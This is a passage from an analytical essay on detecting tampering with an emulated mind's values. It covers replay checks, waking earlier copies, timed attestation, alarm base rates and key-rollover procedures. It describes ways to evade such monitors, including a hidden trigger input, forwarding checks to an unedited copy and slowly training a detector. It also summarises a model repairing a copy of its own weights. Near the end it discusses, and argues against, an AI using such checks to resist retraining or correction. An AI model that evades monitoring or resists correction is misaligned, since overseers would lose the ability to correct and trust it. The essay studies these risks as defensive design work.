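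The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same alteration. An unrelated fault would probably cause a mismatch, and somebody would look into it. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes by accident, but two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same deliberate alteration unless someone has tampered with both.

Independence can also fail at a lower level, such as the operating system or the processor. A checker from another company is not independent if it reads the trustee's mind through the editor's operating system. In a mailing-list message to Wheeler, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) remarked that one can follow the chain of trust forever, until one takes something on faith. Wheeler had replied that "compiler" can reasonably cover many of these lower-level components. The trustee's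 guardian would also have to decide which components to trust without checking.

### Replaying a day

Wheeler's method needs source code, which a mind usually lacks. An emulation has something comparable, because Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires its next state to follow from its present state and input by a fixed rule. A guardian who had the trustee's state on Monday morning and a complete record of what she saw and heard that day could recompute her Monday night state on a separate machine. If the result differed from her actual state, something other than her experience must have changed her.

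This is an extrapolation from compilers, and it would be hard to do in practice. The record would have to include any random numbers the emulation used, and both machines would have to round their arithmetic in the same way, or tiny differences would grow. But unlike copies and sentinels, a replay wouldn't raise false alarms over ordinary learning, because the replayed trustee would learn the same things.

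Replaying every day would also double the computing required, give the guardian a record of her private life, and create a second woman who lived through Monday and then stopped. The guardian could instead replay 5% of days, chosen at random after she had sealed the states at the start and end of each. An edit during one day would then have a 5% chance of exposure. Replay would miss a forged letter, because the letter would be part of the input.

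### Waking an earlier self

The guardian could also consult an earlier version of the trustee. Forethought proposes this for institutions that want to keep their values for a very long time and whose main concern is drift. For a difficult question, the institution starts a fresh copy of a stored mind, which has had no opportunity to drift, and asks it to judge. Copies that have learned less supervise minds that have to keep learning. The less-informed copy gets a short, faithful summary of what the other mind wants to do, and objects if the plan would break a rule that the copy never wanted broken.

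Suppose the guardian wakes a copy of the trustee made in her first year and tells it that the trustee now plans to hand over the archive without asking the families. The copy would object at once.

The weak point is the summary given to the copy. If the families have since given the archive to a library and released her from the promise, but the guardian leaves that out, the copy raises a false alarm. The editor, if he writes the summary, can invent a release that never happened. Forethought suggests waking several copies, presenting the facts to each in a different order, and letting the copies advise on how to inform one another. If they disagree, the presentation has probably influenced their answers. This doesn't help if all the summaries mention the same forged release.

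A sibling, a copy that separated from the trustee some years ago and has had its own experiences since, would know more about the present. Forethought treats a lasting disagreement between minds with somewhat different experiences as a possible sign of drift. But a sibling may have changed honestly, or the editor may have tampered with it too. The siblings could protect their histories by linking their logs, as Schneier and Kelsey propose for machines. Each would record the other's latest running fingerprint in its own log. An editor who wanted to rewrite one sibling's past would then have to tamper with the other's log as well.

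Interviewers can't try every question, and Forethought points out that a mind could behave well except when it meets an input that is easy to recognise but that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. An editor who had multiplied two secret primes together could make the trustee release the archive to anyone who recited them, and her siblings would never guess the primes. Forethought suggests supervising a mind whenever such an unusual input appears, or looking directly at its thoughts. It also warns that frequently resetting and testing human-like minds would raise severe ethical problems.

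### Timing the answer

A guardian has a clock that the editor can't reset, which makes timed checks possible. SWATT, a 2004 scheme for small devices such as sensors, works roughly as follows. The verifier sends the device a random number, which determines a long, unpredictable sequence of places in its memory. The device combines the contents of those places into a checksum and returns it. An intruder who has changed part of the memory can still give the right answer if he keeps the original contents elsewhere, but he has to test at every step whether the next place is one he changed. The verifier can detect this delay because it knows how long an unaltered device takes.

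Suppose an honest answer takes 2 seconds and the extra tests add 10%. Ordinary network delays could hide that 0.2-second difference. If the verifier makes the sequence ten times as long, the difference grows to 2 seconds, which is easy to notice.

The intruder can run the device faster, pass the question to a quicker machine, or restore the original contents just before the check and remove them afterwards. These tricks are hard to carry out on a small sensor but much easier for an editor who owns the hardware of an emulated mind. The guardian would need to know exactly which machine the trustee runs on, and that it had no help. Even then, a quick, correct answer would show only that her memory was intact during those few seconds.

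### Who asks for the check

An edited trustee who feels normal may see no reason to ask for checks, so the guardian has to start them, on a schedule or at random. The guardian should treat a missing seal as a warning, but make enquiries before raising the alarm, because a seal can fail to arrive for innocent reasons. If that happens on 1% of days, there is a 97% chance of at least one missing seal in a year.

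She may also write to the guardian and sincerely ask to end the arrangement. If the guardian simply agrees, the editor only needs to make her want to leave. She could agree in advance that cancelling takes 30 days and requires the consent of an archived copy of her. The drawback is that an honest trustee who has outgrown the arrangement must persuade a copy with her old opinions to let her go.

Little of this is strictly self-detection. Before any edit, the trustee chose what to protect, sealed it, and appointed people to check it. After the edit, they make the comparison and tell her the result, much as a sister may tell someone about their memory loss. The trustee can still look up her published fingerprint herself, but she has to trust that the newspaper she receives is genuine.

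### An editor between the trustee and her guardians

An editor who controls the trustee's messages can show her a false newspaper and forge letters from the guardian telling her that every check has passed. A digital signature wouldn't help, because he can replace the verification key in her memory.

He can deceive the guardian too, by privately running an unedited copy of the trustee and forwarding the guardian's questions to it. The copy answers honestly, makes valid seals, and remembers her sister's holiday, so the guardian finds nothing wrong while the edited trustee looks after the archive.

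The guardians can close this gap by taking part in the decision to release the papers. Suppose the archive opens only with a key whose pieces they hold. The edited trustee then has to ask them for the key, and they can ask her whether she wants to release the papers and why. If the editor forwards that question to the unedited copy, it will say no. If he lets the edited trustee answer, the guardians are finally examining the edited mind. He might still give the unedited copy false news about the families, so the guardians should check with the families themselves.

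The arrangement gives the guardians a good deal of power. If enough of them work for the editor, they can vouch for a trustee he has edited. They can also report an honest change of heart as tampering, hoping somebody will restore a version of her that suits them better. Choosing guardians who answer to different people makes both kinds of abuse harder. One of the families could reasonably hold a piece of the key.

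## Deciding what a mismatch means and what to do about it

If a check on the trustee alerts her guardian to a mismatch, the alarm is probably false, even if the check is good, because tampering is rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Assume that tampering has a 1 in 10,000 chance per check, that the check catches 90% of it, and that it raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time when nobody has tampered. A million checks then include about 100 cases of tampering. The check catches 90 of them, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is genuine is

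(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 8%.

If the guardian runs the check every day, he will see a false alarm about every three years and a genuine one about every 30.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) did the same calculation for software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He imagined a small site that makes a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) puts the false alarm rate of most detectors at around 1 in 100, with a few at 1 in 1,000.

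Reducing false alarms therefore helps the guardian far more than catching more tampering. If the check caught every edit instead of 90% of them, the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise only from 8% to 9%. If false alarms were ten times rarer, that chance would rise to 47%.

When the check finds nothing, the chance that it has missed an edit is about 1 in 100,000. But that figure also depends on the 90% detection rate. An editor who has used trial runs to learn how to get past the check will almost never set it off, so a clean result gives the guardian almost no evidence that he hasn't made an edit.

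### When two checks agree

The guardian can wait for a second check to confirm the first. If the two are independent, both raise a false alarm only once in a million times, and both catch an edit 81% of the time. The chance that a double alarm is genuine is then

(0.0001 × 0.81) / (0.0001 × 0.81 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 99%.

This gain disappears quickly if the checks share causes of error. For example, a software update that changes how the trustee's memory stores dates could alter both her copies and her sentinels. The table shows how much such overlap matters.

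| How often a false alarm in the first check comes with one in the second | Chance that a double alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent checks) | 99% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |

If the guardian uses AI systems as checkers, he should expect their errors to overlap a good deal. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates from 15 language models. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Choosing models from different families did not noticeably help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* adds that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, and that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

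Checks of different kinds share fewer errors than checks of the same kind, but they still share some. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. Using two different languages reduced this to 21.9% and 5.7%.

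The guardian can also act only when a single check finds several changed sentinels. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that false positives fall very quickly when a system acts only after several flags, though a high enough threshold would catch nobody. On the earlier assumption about ordinary learning, raising the threshold from one to three of the trustee's 200 sentinels cuts false alarms from 18% of months to about 0.1%. It also cuts the chance of detecting an edit that disturbs 1% of her beliefs from 87% to 32%. The 0.1% figure assumes that learning changes sentinels independently, but a new catalogue of the archive might correct three at once.

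### Learning, forgetting and changing her mind

A real mismatch can have causes other than tampering. Nobody seems to have studied how to distinguish the possible causes in a digital mind, but each would probably leave different traces.

| Cause | What the guardian might find |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | One exact copy contains nonsense and the others match |
| Forgetting | Beliefs that she seldom uses fade, a few at a time |
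| Learning | Beliefs about one subject change soon after she reads or hears something about it |
| Considered change of mind | Her judgements change, but the exact copies stay the same until she asks to replace them, and other people remember her talking about it |
| Tampering | A clear new promise appears, and nothing in her recorded experience accounts for it |

An editor who knows what the guardian looks for can imitate most of these. He can spread his changes over a year so they look like forgetting, or put a persuasive letter in her files a week before he edits her.

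Forethought offers a more general test, in the form of three reasons to suspect that a mind's values have drifted after it learned something new:

- What it now wants clearly contradicts what its original version said, as any sensible listener would recognise.
- Its original version, woken and given a faithful summary as described earlier, objects.
- Its judgement depends on something that it agrees ought not to matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

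Suppose three versions of the trustee are each willing to release the archive without asking the families. An editor deleted the first one's promise. A forged letter persuaded the second. The third thought about it for years and concluded that old papers belong to the public. All three contradict the original promise, and the original trustee would object to all three, so neither of the first two signs distinguishes them.

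The third sign could even point to the wrong woman. The one who thought for years might hesitate if she heard the arguments in a different order, because she finds the question difficult. The one whose promise an editor deleted has nothing to weigh, so she might give the same answer every time.

None of the signs identifies who caused a change, and Forethought doesn't claim they do. It wants to know whether values have changed. It acknowledges that its methods for keeping values stable would also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would want.

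To find out who was responsible, the guardian has to trace how the change happened. If the trustee's daily seals show that she held her promise on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, he could replay Wednesday. If the replayed trustee keeps her promise, he should look at who had access to the machine. If she also drops it, the cause may be a forged letter, so he should ask the families whether they wrote to her.

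### Changing a promise properly

Some promises should change. The families might give the archive to a library, for example, and release the trustee from her duty. She then needs a way to replace 20 copies and an outside record without making it easy for an editor to do the same.

The internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, has a similar problem. Computers use a master key to detect forged entries, and the system's operators occasionally have to replace it without causing computers to trust a forger's key. According to DNS-OARC, a group of DNS operators, the current key signs a set of keys that includes the new one. ICANN, which coordinates the system, says computers must observe the new key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. The new key later takes over the signing, and the old one remains visible for a while before the operators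 revoke it.

The latest key replacement took nearly two years. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists January 2025 for publishing the new key, 11 October 2026 for switching to it, and January 2027 for revoking the old one. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, although some systems were reportedly affected.

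ICANN had scheduled the first replacement of the root zone key for October 2017 but postponed it for a year. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) explains that the reports on whether computers had the new key were hard to interpret. Some computers reported keys that the system had never used.

A procedure for the trustee could borrow the signatures, the overlap and the wait:

1. She writes the new promise and her reasons for it.
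2. The guardian runs every check against the old record. If anything fails, the change stops.
3. Both families and at least three of her five guardians approve the exact wording, each after hearing directly from the others.
4. For 30 days the old promise stays in force, and anyone involved can object.
5. She replaces her copies, and the guardians publish the new fingerprint and keep the old one, marked as superseded.

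The families have to agree to a change because the promise protects them, and the trustee has to agree because the promise is hers and the guardians could otherwise rewrite it without her. If a promise protects nobody else, her consent and the guardians' might be enough.

Software updates use a similar rule. The Update Framework, a design for delivering updates safely, requires several keys because thieves may steal one. A program accepts a new set of master keys only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Python-TUF vulnerable to incorrect threshold signature computation for new root metadata*, one version of the software counted several signatures from a single new key as if they came from different keys. The mistake did little harm because the old keys still had to sign. The trustee's guardians should likewise count each person only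 once, however many signatures that person provides.

### Why an editor would wait for a renewal

An editor normally has to make his changes match the record, but during a renewal the trustee changes the record herself. If he can slip an extra clause into the new wording, such as "or if the guardian considers it urgent", she will copy it 20 times and the guardians will publish its fingerprint, and everyone will expect the new copies to differ from the old ones.

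Renewing the sentinels is also risky, because any that she chooses just after an edit will record her edited state. She should never replace them all at once, or at the same time as her copies. If she replaces 20 of her 200 sentinels a month, she still has 180 old ones to check for an edit made during a renewal. If the edit disturbs 1% of her beliefs, she has an 84% chance of detecting it with those 180, compared with 87% with all 200.

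The waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to look for problems. The families should read the final text, not a summary, and the guardian should repeat the checks during the 30 days. A longer wait would give them more time to notice a problem, but it would also bind an honest trustee for longer to a promise that nobody wants her to keep.

### Attacks that use the alarm

An editor may want the check to fail. Suppose he can't change the trustee's promise without leaving a mismatch. He instead changes her sentinel belief about the green trunk, waits for the check to fail, and tells the families that somebody has corrupted her mind. If they dismiss her and appoint the replacement he suggests, he gets the archive without changing her promise. A damaged sentinel shows that something in her mind changed, but not necessarily her promise. The guardian should test the promise separately and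 keep the archive closed while he does so.

An editor can also set off so many false alarms that people stop responding. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He also repeats old advice that burglars should break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards are used to false alarms then. If an editor changed one harmless sentinel every week, the guardian would soon reset the system without looking. A sudden increase in false alarms therefore needs its own investigation.

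A checker that learns from its false alarms is open to another attack. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually train some detectors to treat his activity as normal. If the trustee's checker records a sentinel's current state as correct after each false alarm, an editor can change her beliefs a few at a time, and the checker will update its record to match. Only the renewal procedure should be able to change that record.

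Another attack used against software updates would also work here. To stop anyone from reinstalling an old version with known flaws, an update program rejects any version number lower than the last one it recorded. In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the recorded number far above the true one, so the program rejects every genuine update as outdated. Similarly, an editor could file a forged "version 900" of the trustee's promise, and the real version 4 would then set off the alarm. To prevent this, the checker should ignore any version that the guardians haven't signed.

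The most damaging attack tricks the guardians into restoring a corrupted backup. The editor alters one of the trustee's stored backups, which may be easier than altering her because nobody runs checks on a stored file. He then disturbs a few sentinels in the running trustee, and the guardians respond to the alarm by loading his version. They could also make the mistake of loading a genuine backup from before she gave her promise. They therefore need to check a backup at least as thoroughly as the mind it will replace, using an outside record from the day the backup was made.

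### Pausing, asking and restoring

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for companies. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but a company that ignores them gets no benefit from its detector. The guardian can deal with this by matching his response to the strength of the evidence.

With an 8% chance of tampering, pausing is worthwhile if a wrongful release of the archive would be more than about 12 times as bad as the delay. That is easy to believe, since the delay would set a researcher back a week and a release is permanent. Restoring the trustee from last year's backup on the same evidence would be hard to defend, because she would lose a year of her life and there is a 92% chance that nobody has tampered with her.

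| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | How an editor might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Report and pause | A delay | Causing alarms to keep the archive closed |
| Ask the families and guardians | Their time and some of her privacy | Deceiving or bribing the people asked |
| Vote among copies | Little, if nobody overwrites the minority | Changing most of the copies |
| Restore one record | A legitimate revision of it | Altering the stored record first |
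| Restore the whole mind | Everything learned since the backup | Altering or choosing the backup |

The guardian should start at the top of the table. A pause should cover only irreversible actions, so the trustee can still write letters and see her sister while he investigates. He should save her present state before changing anything, as evidence and because she may be right. If one exact copy contains nonsense and its fingerprint no longer matches the published one, he can replace that copy and leave the rest of her unchanged.

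The people who examine the trustee may also need examining, because a forged letter that persuaded her might persuade them too. Forethought considers this problem for AI systems that test one another. It suggests that if even a few testers suspect the others have drifted, they could raise the alarm and reset both the testers and the system under test. This guards against a persuasive forgery, but it also lets an editor who controls a few testers cause a reset whenever he likes.

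### A model that repaired a copy of itself

A restore requires a sound backup. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested whether a language model could repair a damaged copy of itself without one. They copied a model with 27 billion parameters and overwrote eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with strong random noise. The copy could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems they gave it. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model could read the copy's parameters, write short programs to change them, and run the copy up to 20 times.

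The model's first diagnosis, that the fault was in the earliest layers, was wrong. After several failed repairs, it compared the largest value in each of many matrices with that matrix's typical value. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and no more than about 162 in the others. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others. The copy then solved 33% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. When Fan and colleagues applied only the cap on the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55%, so the other 19 changes had lowered its accuracy.

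The model tested each repair on practice problems with known answers, counting how many the damaged copy got right with and without the repair. It never compared the copy with the original parameters. The repair brought back much of the copy's ability, even though the values the model wrote in the damaged rows were unrelated to the original ones.

The trustee's promise has no answer key of this kind. An edited trustee would be as good at mathematics as before, so a test of ability would show nothing to repair. Fan and colleagues' trials suggest how much damage can go undetected by such a test. When they overwrote the same eight rows with weaker noise, the model solved 70.8% of a set of easy problems, compared with 69.8% before the damage. With noise three times as strong, it still solved 66.7%. To repair a value, the trustee would need a record of what it had been, which her guardians may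 already have.

Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician who treats himself, but an undamaged copy of the model made the repair. An edited trustee who tried to repair herself would be using the judgement that the editor had changed. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it.

### When the values ought to change

A self-check protects bad values as well as good ones, because it only compares the present values with a record, whether or not the recorded values are good. Suppose one of the families lied to the trustee, and the archive contains evidence of a crime. The copies, seals and guardians would hinder a court that ordered her to release it just as they would hinder a thief. If an editor changed her values before she set up the check, it would protect the changed values and report any attempt to restore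 the original ones.

The case for letting a mind defend its values is strongest for an emulated person. She had a life and commitments before anyone could edit her mind, and the owner of her hardware may not wish her well. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that earlier saved states could veto a modification would give her real power over what happens to her.

A newly trained AI system is in a different position because its developers may have accidentally given it the wrong values, and it would judge any correction by those values. If it could veto the correction, nobody could fix the mistake. Researchers have worried that a model might use this kind of check to resist retraining.

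A check that reports to the system's rightful overseers, and does nothing to resist them, avoids much of this conflict. It still exposes an intruder or a dishonest employee, because the overseers receive a report of a change they never approved. If they did approve the change, they confirm that and update the record. The system doesn't have to decide whether a change was rightful. It may pause its own irreversible actions, but never retraining or shutdown, and the overseers can lift the pause.

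One objection is that the overseers may be the ones doing wrong. In Chomanski's example, Balthasar was the only person with authority over the child whose mind he could alter. One answer is to send the report to several independent bodies, such as the developer, an outside auditor and a regulator, and to require more than one of them to approve a change. They would then restrain one another, so the system would not have to. This fails if they all agree on a bad change, because the system can only report what they already know.
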